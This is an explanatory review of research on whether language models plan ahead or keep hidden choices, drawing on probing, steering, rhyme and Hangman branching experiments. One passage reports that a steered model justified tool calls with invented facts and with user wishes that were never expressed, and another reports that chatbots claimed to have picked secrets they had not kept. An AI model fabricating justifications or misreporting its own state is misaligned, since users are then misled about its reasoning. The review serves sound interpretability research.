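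The researchers then continued training Pythia models with 14 million to 2.8 billion parameters, and the gap grew with size from 70 million parameters upwards. These models had already been trained normally, so the gap may partly reflect how well each adapted to the new training method. The study is now mainly of historical interest, since its largest model is small by current standards and its 64-token passages leave little room for long plans.

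### Features with no immediate use

Some small models show a larger gap than GPT-2. Rofin, Naghiyev and Hahn (2026), in *Understanding the Emergence of Seemingly Useless Features in Next-Token Predictors*, trained tiny models on simple children's stories. Normal training gave a loss of 2.53 and myopic training 3.29, so the myopic models gave the correct token less than half as much probability. The models and texts differ too much from Wu and colleagues' for a direct comparison, but pre-caching can clearly matter in a very small model. It wasn't necessary for simple grammar, since probes for parts of speech and grammatical relations did about equally well on both kinds of model.

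Rofin and colleagues identify a third reason why a model might compute something it doesn't need for the next word, which they call circuit sharing. The model uses the same weights at every position, so a computation that helps at some positions also runs at others. For example, Janet's gender may help the model predict the next word in some sentences, and the model may then compute it at every "Janet", even when it isn't preparing for later words.

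Othello provides a test because some squares have no effect on which moves are legal next. A model trained on lists of moves represented these squares less accurately than the others. The researchers repeated the training run and separated each weight update into parts according to its source. Immediate predictions had no measurable influence on how the model represented the irrelevant squares, but pre-caching and circuit sharing both did, and the estimates for sharing tended to be larger. Because sharing can also produce these representations, reading the board with a probe does not by itself show that the model prepares for later moves.

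Repeating the training of a large model would cost too much, so for Gemma 2 2B the researchers measured effects in the finished model. They used a sparse autoencoder, a tool that splits activations into many separate features, and deleted one feature at a time at position $i$. They then compared the effect on later predictions with the effect on the very next one:

$$Q = \frac{\sum_{j > i+1} d_j}{d_{i+1}}$$

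Here $d_j$ is the change in the model's predicted probabilities for token $j$. A high $Q$ means that the feature mostly affects tokens after the next one, as a pre-cached feature would. The researchers also trained linear maps to predict tokens up to five places further on, and found that features with a high $Q$ contributed less to these maps than features the model used immediately. They take this as strong evidence that look-ahead comes from breadcrumbs, not from implicit planning.

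That conclusion is plausible for ordinary text, but the test only covers words that a linear map can predict a few tokens early. A model could pre-cache other information, such as whether a bracket in a computer program is still open. This fits another finding in the paper, that adding high-$Q$ features to the activations made Gemma write more code and punctuation. An average over many texts could also hide rare cases in which a model prepares a particular word.

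### How far ahead the task requires

How far ahead a model prepares also depends on what it has to write. In *Internal Planning in Language Models*, Ustaomeroglu, Askin and colleagues (2025) trained small models on an artificial grammar and on finding paths through networks. They compressed all of a model's activations on the prompt, except those from the last layer, into one of a limited number of codes. They did the same for the last-layer activation at each later token, then measured the mutual information between the two codes.

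In the grammar task, this information fell to about a fifth of its initial value after ten tokens. In the path-finding task, the prompt lists the connections between numbered points in random order, and the model has to write a route from the start to the goal. The information stayed high along the route. On short routes, the activations on the prompt shared more information with the second intermediate point than with the first. Ustaomeroglu and colleagues suggest that the model works backwards from the goal.

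High mutual information could also arise because the prompt lists every connection and the later activations depend on the prompt too. Comparing routes is more informative. Each network contained two correct routes and one incorrect one, with no intermediate points in common. When a model had written one correct route, its activations on the prompt shared 7.6 times as much information with the other correct route as with the incorrect one. On longer routes, the ratio was 1.45. If the activations only copied the connections, they shouldn't favour either route, so the model had probably begun to work out which connections lead to the goal before it wrote anything. It also kept information about a route it didn't take. The study includes no interventions, so it doesn't show that the model used this information.

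### A rhyme before the line begins

In rhyming verse, a writer may need to know how a line will end before starting it. In 2025, Anthropic researchers gave Claude 3.5 Haiku the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", and the model completed the couplet with "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". The researchers found that possible rhymes such as "rabbit" were already active in the model at the end of the first line.

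Fraser-Taliente and colleagues repeated the experiment on Claude Opus 4.6 with their natural language autoencoder. At the line break, the verbalizer's descriptions mentioned a rabbit as the likely ending. The researchers changed "rabbit" to "mouse", "habit" to "house" and "carrots" to "cheese" in the description, then applied the resulting change in the activation only at the line break.

If the edit was strong enough, "mouse" and "house" became the most common endings and appeared about equally often. But the edit succeeded only about half the time, and some lines were garbled, such as one about "a mouse in a house of a cat". The researchers suggest that the plan may matter more at a different layer, that it may be spread over several tokens, or that the reconstruction was too inaccurate.

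Neither new ending rhymes with "grab it". When the model reached the end of the second line, it could have used the first line to find a proper rhyme, but in the successful cases the edit at the line break determined the ending instead. This is good evidence that content at the line break influences a word several tokens later.

The experiment is weaker evidence that the model keeps a finished rhyme word there, because the words in between can change as well. One edited line read "His hunger was like a ferocious mouse", and "ferocious" may have helped produce "mouse". The edit also replaced carrots with cheese, which would make "mouse" more likely even if the model had no planned ending. To rule out the first explanation, researchers could force the model to write "His hunger was like a starving" after the edit and see whether the last word still changes. To rule out the second, they could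 keep the carrots and replace "rabbit" with another word that rhymes.

### Tool calls before the visible reasoning

Many current models write out their reasoning before they answer, which raises the question of whether the reasoning determines the decision. Esakkiraja, Akhiyarov and colleagues (2026), in *Therefore I am. I Think*, studied how models decide whether to call an external tool, such as a weather service, or respond without one. Using two collections of requests, they trained linear probes on the activations of Qwen3 4B and GLM-Z1 9B just before the first token of reasoning.

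They scored the probes by AUROC, the chance that a probe gives a higher score to a random case with a tool call than to a random case without one. Guessing gives 0.5. The probes scored above 0.95 in three of the four combinations of model and collection, and above 0.90 in all four. Their early predictions matched those of probes at the end of the reasoning more than 80% of the time. The predictions at the end almost always matched the actual decision.

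Scores this high don't show that the model has decided. Suppose a model calls a tool in 90% of runs on half of the prompts and in 10% of runs on the other half. A probe that can only detect which half a prompt belongs to has an AUROC of

$$0.9 \times 0.9 + \tfrac{1}{2}\,(0.9 \times 0.1 + 0.1 \times 0.9) = 0.90$$

where ties count as half. Every decision is still open when the reasoning begins, and the probe has detected only a strong tendency. The tendency may also be an echo of the prompt. Some prompts list no tools at all, for example, so even a classifier based on words could predict some decisions.

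Esakkiraja and colleagues then steered the models with the average difference between activations that preceded a tool call and those that didn't. At the greatest strength, this reversed between 11% and 79% of decisions when the models reasoned first. A direction from an unrelated true-or-false task reversed none. The tool-call direction therefore influences the decision. But they applied it throughout the response as well as to the prompt, so it could have acted during the reasoning or at the decision itself, and the result doesn't show that the state before the reasoning was responsible.

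One comparison suggests that steering works partly through the model's reasoning. On the first collection, steering towards a tool call changed 62% of Qwen's decisions when the model reasoned first and 29% when it answered directly. When steered, Qwen often justified the tool call in its reasoning. For example, when a user asked for the song "Baby Shark" and the only available tool set the volume, Qwen normally explained that it couldn't play music. After steering, it reasoned that it should set the volume to 100. Two other language models classified such responses. They agreed on 58 of the changed decisions and classified 53 of those as relying on invented facts or on wishes that the user hadn't expressed.

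The probes did worse early in the reasoning and recovered by the end. This could mean that the model reconsidered, or that its decision remained in the cache but wasn't readable at every token.

### When an answer stops changing

A model's own probabilities provide another measure, which doesn't depend on a probe. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *When Does a Language Model Commit?*, had Qwen3 4B write a short response that ended in a verdict, for example on whether the sum of four numbers is even. After each token, they computed how strongly the model favoured one verdict over the other:

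$$\delta = \log p(\text{yes}) - \log p(\text{no})$$

These are the probabilities of complete answer phrases after the text so far. If $\delta = 2$, "yes" has about 88% of the two answers' combined probability. Zhang and colleagues say that the model commits at the first token where $\delta$ favours the eventual answer by at least 2 and after which the favoured answer never changes.

In three versions of the task, the model committed to its verdict an average of 17 to 20 tokens before writing it. When the question was whether one sum was larger than another, the average was 31 tokens, at which point the model had written only five or six tokens. The measure follows the model's answer rather than the correct one. In eight responses to the comparison task, the model committed to a wrong verdict an average of 19 tokens before writing it. In a stricter repetition of the experiments, the model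 still committed early, but by fewer tokens.

Zhang and colleagues explain why a simpler test, restarting the model from an intermediate token to see whether it reaches the same verdict, proves nothing in their experiments. Their model always chose the most probable token, so a restart reproduces the rest of the response exactly, even if the two verdicts were almost equally likely at that point.

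Their measure has a different weakness. If the two answer phrases differ only in their last word, $\delta$ depends on what the model predicts after the rest of the phrase. The phrase can then prompt the model to compute an answer it hadn't yet computed, as the sentence "I think the gender of this user is" can. Linear probes partly address this problem because they could predict $\delta$ from the activations at the current token, without the answer phrase, with correlations of 0.93 to 0.96. But the correlation fell to about 0.4 when the wording of the prompt was new to the probe.

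Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that an early lead for one verdict doesn't show that the remaining text is irrelevant. If the response has already stated the sum, for instance, that text determines the verdict, and the model may recompute it at each token. When they steered the activations, $\delta$ shifted slightly, but the final answers didn't reliably change. We can't tell from this experiment whether the verdict was too firmly set for steering to change or the steering missed what determined it.

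### Choosing between two documents

*Hidden Commitment* (Assefa and Cho, 2026) provides less clear evidence that a model decides before it writes, because the researchers measured activations at the tokens of the answer itself. They gave Qwen3.5 0.8B a question with two contradictory documents, such as one dating the first Pokémon game to 1996 and another dating it to 1989. The model often gave one date without mentioning the conflict. A single direction in the activations showed which document the model was following, with an AUROC of 0.994. The direction worked equally well when the researchers swapped the documents, so it wasn't just detecting which document came first.

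The signal was much weaker at the end of the prompt and at the first token of the response, so the direction shows a choice mainly while the model is writing it. Part of the signal may even come from the answer, since activations at "1989" also encode the word itself. Assefa and Cho found the same pattern when the two answers had similar wording, which makes it less likely that the signal merely reflects the answer's words but doesn't rule it out.

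Steering again shows that the direction influences the model's choice, but not when the model makes it. Without steering, the model followed the second document in 51.5% of cases. Steering along the direction raised this to 74.7% with one sign and lowered it to 32.2% with the other, while a random direction left it almost unchanged. The researchers steered both the end of the prompt and the beginning of the answer, so the model may not have chosen until it began answering. In Gemma 3 1B, the direction was similarly easy to read, but steering along it changed only 28 of 960 answers, compared with 2 for a random direction.

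It was easier to predict whether Qwen would mention the conflict at all than which document it would choose. Just before the response, a direction in the model's internal state separated responses that disclosed the conflict from those that didn't with an AUROC of 0.77. The AUROC was 0.86 for responses that also refused to pick a side. The model apparently has some tendency towards a kind of response before it writes anything.

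### Testing whether a decision is settled

A decision is settled only if the later text no longer affects it. Three interventions could test this for a tool call, although none of these studies carried out the full set:

| Intervention | Only a tendency | Settled and stored before the reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Sample many responses from the end of the prompt | The decision varies | The decision is almost always the same |
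| Replace the reasoning with an argument for the other option | The decision often follows the new argument | The decision stays the same |
| Change only the activations before the reasoning, and keep the words of the reasoning fixed | The decision stays the same | The decision changes |

The easiest test is to run the same prompt several times, which works only if tokens are chosen partly at random. If the decision varies between runs, the activations at the end of the prompt can't have settled it, because they are the same in every run. But getting the same decision every time doesn't prove that the model stored it in advance, because the model could repeat the same calculation in each run, starting only at the last token before it states the decision.

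Replacing a model's written reasoning with a different argument tests whether its decision can still change. If the decision stays the same, the model may have already made it before the replacement, or it may have used the request to reach the same conclusion again.

The last intervention can distinguish between these explanations. It works like the mixed caches for the stories about the top. After the model has processed the request and the reasoning, researchers would replace only the cache entries at the end of the prompt with those from a request that leads to the opposite decision. If the decision changes, the model used something from the end of the prompt. The two requests should differ as little as possible so that the replacement doesn't carry over other details, such as which tools are available.

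## Secret choices tested with repeated and branched conversations

A user asks a chatbot to think of a number from 1 to 10 without revealing it, and the chatbot replies, "Done." Unlike Janet's story, which determines who has the top, this conversation doesn't determine the number. If the model has picked one, it is a run-specific choice that can exist only in the activations until the chatbot names it. Researchers can test for such a choice without a probe by returning to the same point in the conversation several times, asking for the number each time, and comparing the answers.

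Shanahan, McDonell and Reynolds (2023), in *Role-Play with Large Language Models*, applied this idea to twenty questions, a game in which one player thinks of an object and the other tries to identify it with yes-or-no questions. If the chatbot is asked to think of the object and the user gives up, the chatbot names an object that fits all its answers. When the user regenerates that reply, the chatbot sometimes names a different object that also fits. Shanahan and colleagues conclude that the chatbot never committed to an object. They describe every object that fits the answers so far as still possible until the chatbot names one.

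*Demystifying the oracle* (2026), which presents a classroom version of the game, compares this to a variant described by the physicist John Wheeler. In Wheeler's version, the other players secretly agree not to choose a word, and each answer only has to fit the earlier ones. The guesser still arrives at a word that nobody had in mind when the game began.

The state before the reply is the same each time the conversation is repeated, as it is in repeated runs of a tool-call prompt. If that state contained a choice of one object and the model reported it faithfully, every reply would name that object.

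### When the answers agree anyway

Agreement between regenerated answers is harder to interpret than disagreement. In an invented example, a model that has chosen nothing answers "7" with probability 0.7 and spreads the remaining 0.3 evenly over the other nine numbers. Two independent answers then agree with probability

$$0.7^2 + 9 \times \left(\frac{0.3}{9}\right)^2 = 0.49 + 0.01 = 0.50$$

The two answers match in half of all pairs, although the model draws a new number every time. Someone who expected 10% of pairs to match by chance could easily mistake this for an unreliable memory of a real choice.

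To detect a run-specific choice, researchers need to compare two kinds of pairs. They can ask for the number twice from the same point in one conversation, or once in each of two conversations with the same text. With the invented probabilities, and always "7" as the fixed secret, the rates of agreement would be:

| What the model does | Same conversation | Two conversations with the same text |
|---|---|---|
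| Draws a number only when asked | 50% | 50% |
| Uses the same secret number in every run | 100% | 100% |
| Picks a number for each run and keeps it | 100% | 50% |

A standard transformer can't produce the last row, because two conversations with the same text have the same state. It can produce the second-to-last row, whether it works out its number at "Done" or only when the user asks.

Real models do have favourite numbers. Huang, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *On the Failure of Latent State Persistence in Large Language Models*, told 17 models to think of a number from 1 to 10. They then asked "Is the number you're thinking of 1?" and so on up to 10, each in a separate conversation and 200 times per number. A model that holds one number and answers honestly says yes only to that number, so the rates of "yes" should add up to 1:

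$$\sum_{i=1}^{10} P(\text{yes} \mid \text{"Is it } i\text{?"}) = 1$$

For 11 of the 17 models, the sum was at most 0.05, so these models almost always said no. One version of GPT-4o came close to the correct value of 1, with a sum of 1.085. It said yes to 7 in 60.5% of runs, to 6 in 20% and to 8 in 12.5%. But the text before each of these answers was the same in every run, so the runs can't have differed in a number the model had already picked. The sum also depended on the range. It was 2.18 for numbers up to 3 and 0.08 for numbers up to 20, so the value near 1 for ten numbers looks like a coincidence.

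### Rock, paper, scissors

*Why LLMs Cannot Think and How to Fix It* (Jahrens and Martinetz, 2025) makes the general argument with a game of rock, paper, scissors. The user asks the chatbot to pick one of the three without naming it, the chatbot claims to have done so, and the user asks what it picked. If it had really picked one, the probabilities for its answer should strongly favour that option.

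Jahrens and Martinetz define a thought as hidden information that influences the output and is not a deterministic function of the text. For a model with state $\text{State}_t$, next output $Y_t$ and text $X_1, \ldots, X_t$, this would require a positive value of the mutual information $I(\text{State}_t; Y_t \mid X_1, \ldots, X_t)$. But the text determines the state:

$$\text{State}_t = f(X_1, \ldots, X_t) \quad\Rightarrow\quad I(\text{State}_t; Y_t \mid X_1, \ldots, X_t) = 0$$

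An ideal reader who knows the text can't predict the answer any better by also looking at the state. This rules out a choice specific to one run, but not stored information in general. A model can infer while reading that Jack has the top and use this conclusion later, and the mutual information is still zero because the ideal reader could have inferred it too. The claim in the title therefore depends on a definition of thought that excludes every conclusion a model draws from its text.

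Their second argument is based on training. Many people might have had this conversation, and some would have picked rock, others paper or scissors. A model trained to predict text learns the mixture, so its probabilities stay spread over all three. This explains why a model might not favour one option, but training data can also produce a strong preference, such as GPT-4o's for 7. Jahrens and Martinetz would count such a preference as a bias rather than a thought.

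One objection is that a computer doesn't pick tokens truly at random. The program picks them using numbers generated from a starting value, the seed, so a fixed seed determines the whole conversation in advance. Jahrens and Martinetz reply that a choice fixed by the seed would be very fragile. With the same seed, changing "what did you choose?" to "what is your choice?" may change the answer, although the choice was supposedly made earlier. The seed is also part of the program that picks the tokens, so the model's activations contain no information about it until it has affected a token.

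They propose adding a random vector to the input at the start of each conversation. Developers would train the model on several continuations for each vector, all based on the same unspoken decision. Two conversations with the same words could then have different states, which would make the last row of the table possible. The paper is theoretical and doesn't test this.

### Hangman in forked conversations

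Baldelli, Zouaq and colleagues (2026) used branching as a systematic test in *LLMs Can't Play Hangman*. In Hangman, the host thinks of a word and shows a blank for each letter, and the player guesses letters. The researchers had a language model host the game and a simple program guess. In a second game, the model played a patient with a hidden illness, and the program asked about symptoms.

After four turns, the researchers copied the conversation into several branches. In one branch, they asked the model to reveal its secret. In each of the others, they asked whether the secret was one particular candidate. The five candidates included the revealed secret and were all meant to fit everything the model had said. The model passed if it confirmed the secret it had revealed and denied the other four.

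Suppose the program has guessed S, O and I, none of which is in the six-letter word, and the model reveals "planet" in the first branch. "Puzzle" would also fit. The researchers sort the results as follows:

| Result | What the model does |
|---|---|
| Self-consistent | Confirms "planet" and denies the other candidates |
| Over-confirmation | Confirms "planet" but also "puzzle" |
| State substitution | Denies "planet" and confirms "puzzle" |
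| All denial | Denies every candidate |
| Leakage | Had already given the word away during the game |

They ran 50 games for each combination of model, game and type of memory. Besides the plain model, they tested four existing memory systems, which save and retrieve parts of earlier conversation. Another version kept all the model's hidden reasoning in its input. In the researchers' own system, a separate step rewrote a short set of private notes after every turn, and the model received these notes with the next message. These are the percentages of self-consistent games:

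| Game and model | No memory | Best of four memory systems | All reasoning kept | Private notes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hangman, GPT-OSS 20B | 2 | 6 | 94 | 76 |
| Hangman, GPT-OSS 120B | 12 | 14 | 82 | 98 |
| Hangman, Qwen3 32B | 4 | 6 | 94 | 92 |
| Hangman, Qwen3 235B | 12 | 8 | 98 | 100 |
| Diagnosis, GPT-OSS 20B | 2 | 4 | 66 | 70 |
| Diagnosis, GPT-OSS 120B | 26 | 50 | 54 | 96 |
| Diagnosis, Qwen3 32B | 12 | 20 | 16 | 18 |
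| Diagnosis, Qwen3 235B | 14 | 28 | 82 | 56 |

A host that said yes to each candidate independently with probability 0.2 would pass about 8% of games ($0.2 \times 0.8^4$). The models without memory passed Hangman games at about this rate. The result didn't depend much on where the conversation branched. When the researchers branched it after two, four, six or eight turns, GPT-OSS 120B passed 8% to 18% of Hangman games without memory and 96% to 98% with private notes.

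The private notes work because they put the secret into text. In one game of Hangman, they contained the secret word "puzzle", the letters guessed so far and the remaining lives. They usually took up fewer than 100 tokens, about a tenth of what the full reasoning required. With notes, Qwen3 32B still tended to reveal the illness during the diagnosis game, which counts as a failure even if the model remembers it correctly. When the same model had to decide whether to update its notes, its score in Hangman fell from 92% to 12%.

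Baldelli and colleagues conclude that the existing memory systems did no better than the plain models. This is true of Hangman, but in the diagnosis game one of these systems raised GPT-OSS 120B's score from 26% to 50%. These systems save what the player and the model have said, which shouldn't include the secret. The model may have passed some of these games because it tended to name the same illness. It often named sarcoidosis when asked to reveal its secret, and a model that names the same illness in every branch can pass without remembering a secret.

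### What the impossibility theorem excludes

Baldelli and colleagues also offer a proof that a model without private memory can't play such games properly. It concerns hosts whose reply $y_t$ depends only on the public conversation $H_{t-1}$, the player's new message $x_t$ and chance:

$$y_t \sim \pi(\cdot \mid H_{t-1}, x_t)$$

According to the theorem, no such host can guarantee both that the conversation leaves more than one secret possible until the rules of the game settle it, and that, for some fixed secret $s$, every reply is $\mathcal{R}(s, H_{t-1}, x_t)$, the reply the rules require.

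For the proof, suppose the conversation so far fits both "planet" and "puzzle", and the player guesses A. The host has to show an A in the third place if the secret is "planet", and say that there is no A if it is "puzzle". The conversation is the same in both cases, so the host gives each reply with the same probability in both. It therefore can't always be right in both cases, even if it chooses its reply at random.

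The proof therefore compares two games with the same conversation but different secrets. Its conclusion follows if the secret can differ between such games. But the definition only requires the replies to fit some fixed secret, so a host can meet it by using "planet" in every game. Until the player has guessed enough letters, the conversation is also consistent with "puzzle". This host satisfies both conditions without any private memory, so the theorem is false as stated. The Taboo model, whose secret word comes from its weights, shows that a real model can have the same secret in every conversation.

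The secret doesn't even have to be the same in all games. A host could derive it from the opening exchange $H_1$ by a fixed rule,

$$s = g(H_1)$$

for example "planet" if the player's first message has an even number of words and "puzzle" otherwise. The opening exchange never changes, so the host can apply the rule again at every turn and always get the same word. If the host's own first reply varies by chance, the rule could use that reply, and games with the same first message could then have different secrets. The choice would be in the text, but in a code that the player doesn't know. Shanahan and colleagues had mentioned such a coded record as one way for a chatbot to commit to an object, along with an internal monologue that the user doesn't see.

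A narrower version of the theorem holds. If two runs have the same conversation so far, a host without private memory can't keep different secrets in them. The proof concludes that consistency must fail "for some secret". This is correct if someone else draws the word at random and the host has to be able to play any possible word without seeing it in the conversation.

So the architecture alone doesn't explain the low scores. GPT-OSS 120B revealed "planet" more often than any other word, and it could have passed many more games by using that word whenever the letters allowed it. Instead, it usually confirmed several candidates. The models evidently didn't follow a fixed rule for choosing a secret consistently enough to give matching answers, although the proof doesn't rule out that they could learn one.

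### Asking again after every question

A model can contradict itself during a game even when it has been told the secret. Huang and colleagues had GPT-4o think of an object and answer up to 250 comparisons, such as whether the object was heavier than an elephant. It finished only 13.5% of games without contradicting itself, which they attribute mainly to the lack of a persistent secret. But when they told the model at every step what the object was, it still finished only 21% of games, and 27.5% when they also supplied the correct ranking of all objects. A missing secret can therefore explain only a small part of the failures.

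Luo, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Probing the Lack of Stable Internal Beliefs in LLMs*, looked for changes that might leave no contradiction. They gave a model ten numbers or ten things, each with an index from 0 to 9, and told it to choose one secretly. Another model asked yes-or-no questions. After every answer, the researchers copied the conversation and asked the copy for the index of the secret, then continued the original without this question. They call the number of changes in the reported index, divided by the number of turns, the drift rate. These are the average rates in percent:

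| Model | Numbers | Numbers, with reasoning | Things | Things, with reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seed-1.6 | 17.4 | 28.6 | 11.3 | 11.1 |
| DeepSeek-v3.1 | 38.5 | 54.3 | 37.7 | 27.0 |
| GPT-4o | 43.4 | – | 22.6 | – |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 100.0 | 71.2 | 12.3 | 33.4 |

The reported index changed at least once in almost every game. Luo and colleagues always took the most probable token for most models, so random sampling doesn't explain the changes in those models. GPT-4o's index kept changing even though a judge model found no contradictions in its answers.

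Luo and colleagues interpret the reported index as the model's internal belief at that turn and the changes as shifts in a hidden goal. But the model might have had no goal to change. If it has picked nothing, it has to find a suitable number each time someone asks, and every new question and answer can change which number seems most suitable. Sometimes the number has to change for the model to remain consistent. If the model would name 34 now but then answers "no" when the other player asks whether the number is even, it has to name an odd number the next time.

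The researchers also trained Qwen 2.5 14B to keep its later probabilities close to those it gave when first asked. This lowered the drift rate in the number game from 36.8% to 14.0%, but the judge still found contradictions in every game. The training made the reported number more stable but did not make the answers fit it, so a stable report is not enough to show that a secret guides the model's answers during the game.

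Shkolnikov (2026), in *From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms*, a preprint by an independent researcher, replies to Luo and colleagues with a controlled comparison. He showed Gemma 4 26B and Qwen 3.6 27B ten numbered options and told them to choose one secretly and respond only with "DONE". He supplied the "DONE" himself rather than letting the model generate it, so all runs with these options had the same text. When he later asked each model which option it had chosen, its answers were spread over the ten options.

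In another condition, the opening instructions also included the sentence "Your secret choice for this game is index 8." The models then gave option 8 about 99.9% of the answer probability. When asked instead for the number listed under that index, both models answered correctly in all 160 cases. Stating the choice also kept the drift rate close to zero when questions were repeated, whereas without a stated choice the answers changed much as they had in the earlier study.

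Shkolnikov also had the model pick an option by chance and then included the result in the conversation. The model's later answers favoured this option in about 99% of branches. When he asked for reasons, the model explained whichever option it had ended up with, so its explanation is not evidence that it had made the choice earlier.

The comparison shows that these models can reliably report a choice once it is in their text, but not that they can keep one in their activations alone, because the model can look up option 8 in the text. Shkolnikov writes that the models retained a hidden choice "when it actually existed", but that choice was hidden only from the other player.

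Part of the drift without a stated choice also comes from the design. Shkolnikov also scripted the answers during the game, and they gradually ruled out every option except 8. A model that first named option 3 therefore had to change its answer to stay consistent, while a model that had been told "8" never had to. He included another condition in which the questions exclude no options, and comparing its drift with the main condition's would show how many of the changes the script forces. The experiment used only one set of ten options and one target, so it is unclear how much the exact probabilities depend on them.

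All these experiments measure only answers, so they can't rule out that a model settles on a number at "DONE" by the same fixed rule in every run. Researchers could test this with a mixed cache in which only the entries at "DONE" come from a conversation whose instructions name option 4. If the model then answered "4", later positions would be able to use a choice available only at that token. To show that the model normally makes such a choice, the researchers would also have to find its usual answer in the original activations at "DONE" and show that removing it changes the later answer.

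### Reasoning that the user can't see

An interface may hide a model's written reasoning from the user, but for the model it is text like any other. If the model writes "the secret word is planet" there, chance can influence which word it picks, so two runs with the same visible conversation can have different secrets. Their full texts differ, because each one states its secret, even if the user never sees it.

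Jahrens and Martinetz accept that hidden reasoning lets a model make a decision and build on it. They object only that the model has to express the decision in language, and they leave open whether this is a real limitation.

Good performance by a reasoning model is not evidence of an early choice either. Huang and colleagues asked models to think of four numbers and then to repeat, move and discard them in a series of steps. If the steps are followed correctly, the last remaining number always equals one that the model set aside earlier. Without written reasoning, the best model, Llama 3.1 405B, got matching numbers in 26% of trials. DeepSeek-R1, which reasons in writing, did so in all 150 trials. But the earlier replies, such as "I've got 4 numbers", were scripted, so R1 could have chosen its numbers only after the final question and carried out all the steps then.

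A choice lasts from one turn to the next only if the software keeps the reasoning in the model's input. Baldelli and colleagues' version that kept all reasoning passed 82% to 98% of Hangman games. They write that standard chat interfaces discard the reasoning between turns, citing OpenAI and Hugging Face documentation consulted between September and November 2025. Developers can change what an interface keeps without changing the model, so their claim about chat interfaces may not hold for products in autumn 2026.

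Their own example comes from a game of Hangman with Gemini 3 on 25 November 2025. A summary of its hidden reasoning showed that it had chosen "GALAXY", and it displayed six blanks. When the player asked whether the word contained an A, the new summary gave the word as "JUNGLE", and Gemini answered no. This is what we would expect if the interface had dropped the first word, though it is only one game and the summaries may omit parts of the reasoning. ChatGPT and Claude also played along. When the researchers asked all three whether the word was written down anywhere, they said it wasn't. These answers add little evidence, since a model can tell from the conversation that no word is there.

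Discarded reasoning might also explain why reasoning didn't eliminate drift in Luo and colleagues' games. They suspect the models overthink simple tasks. But if each turn's reasoning was missing from the next, the model had to choose again every time someone asked, and longer reasoning gave it more chances to arrive at a different number.
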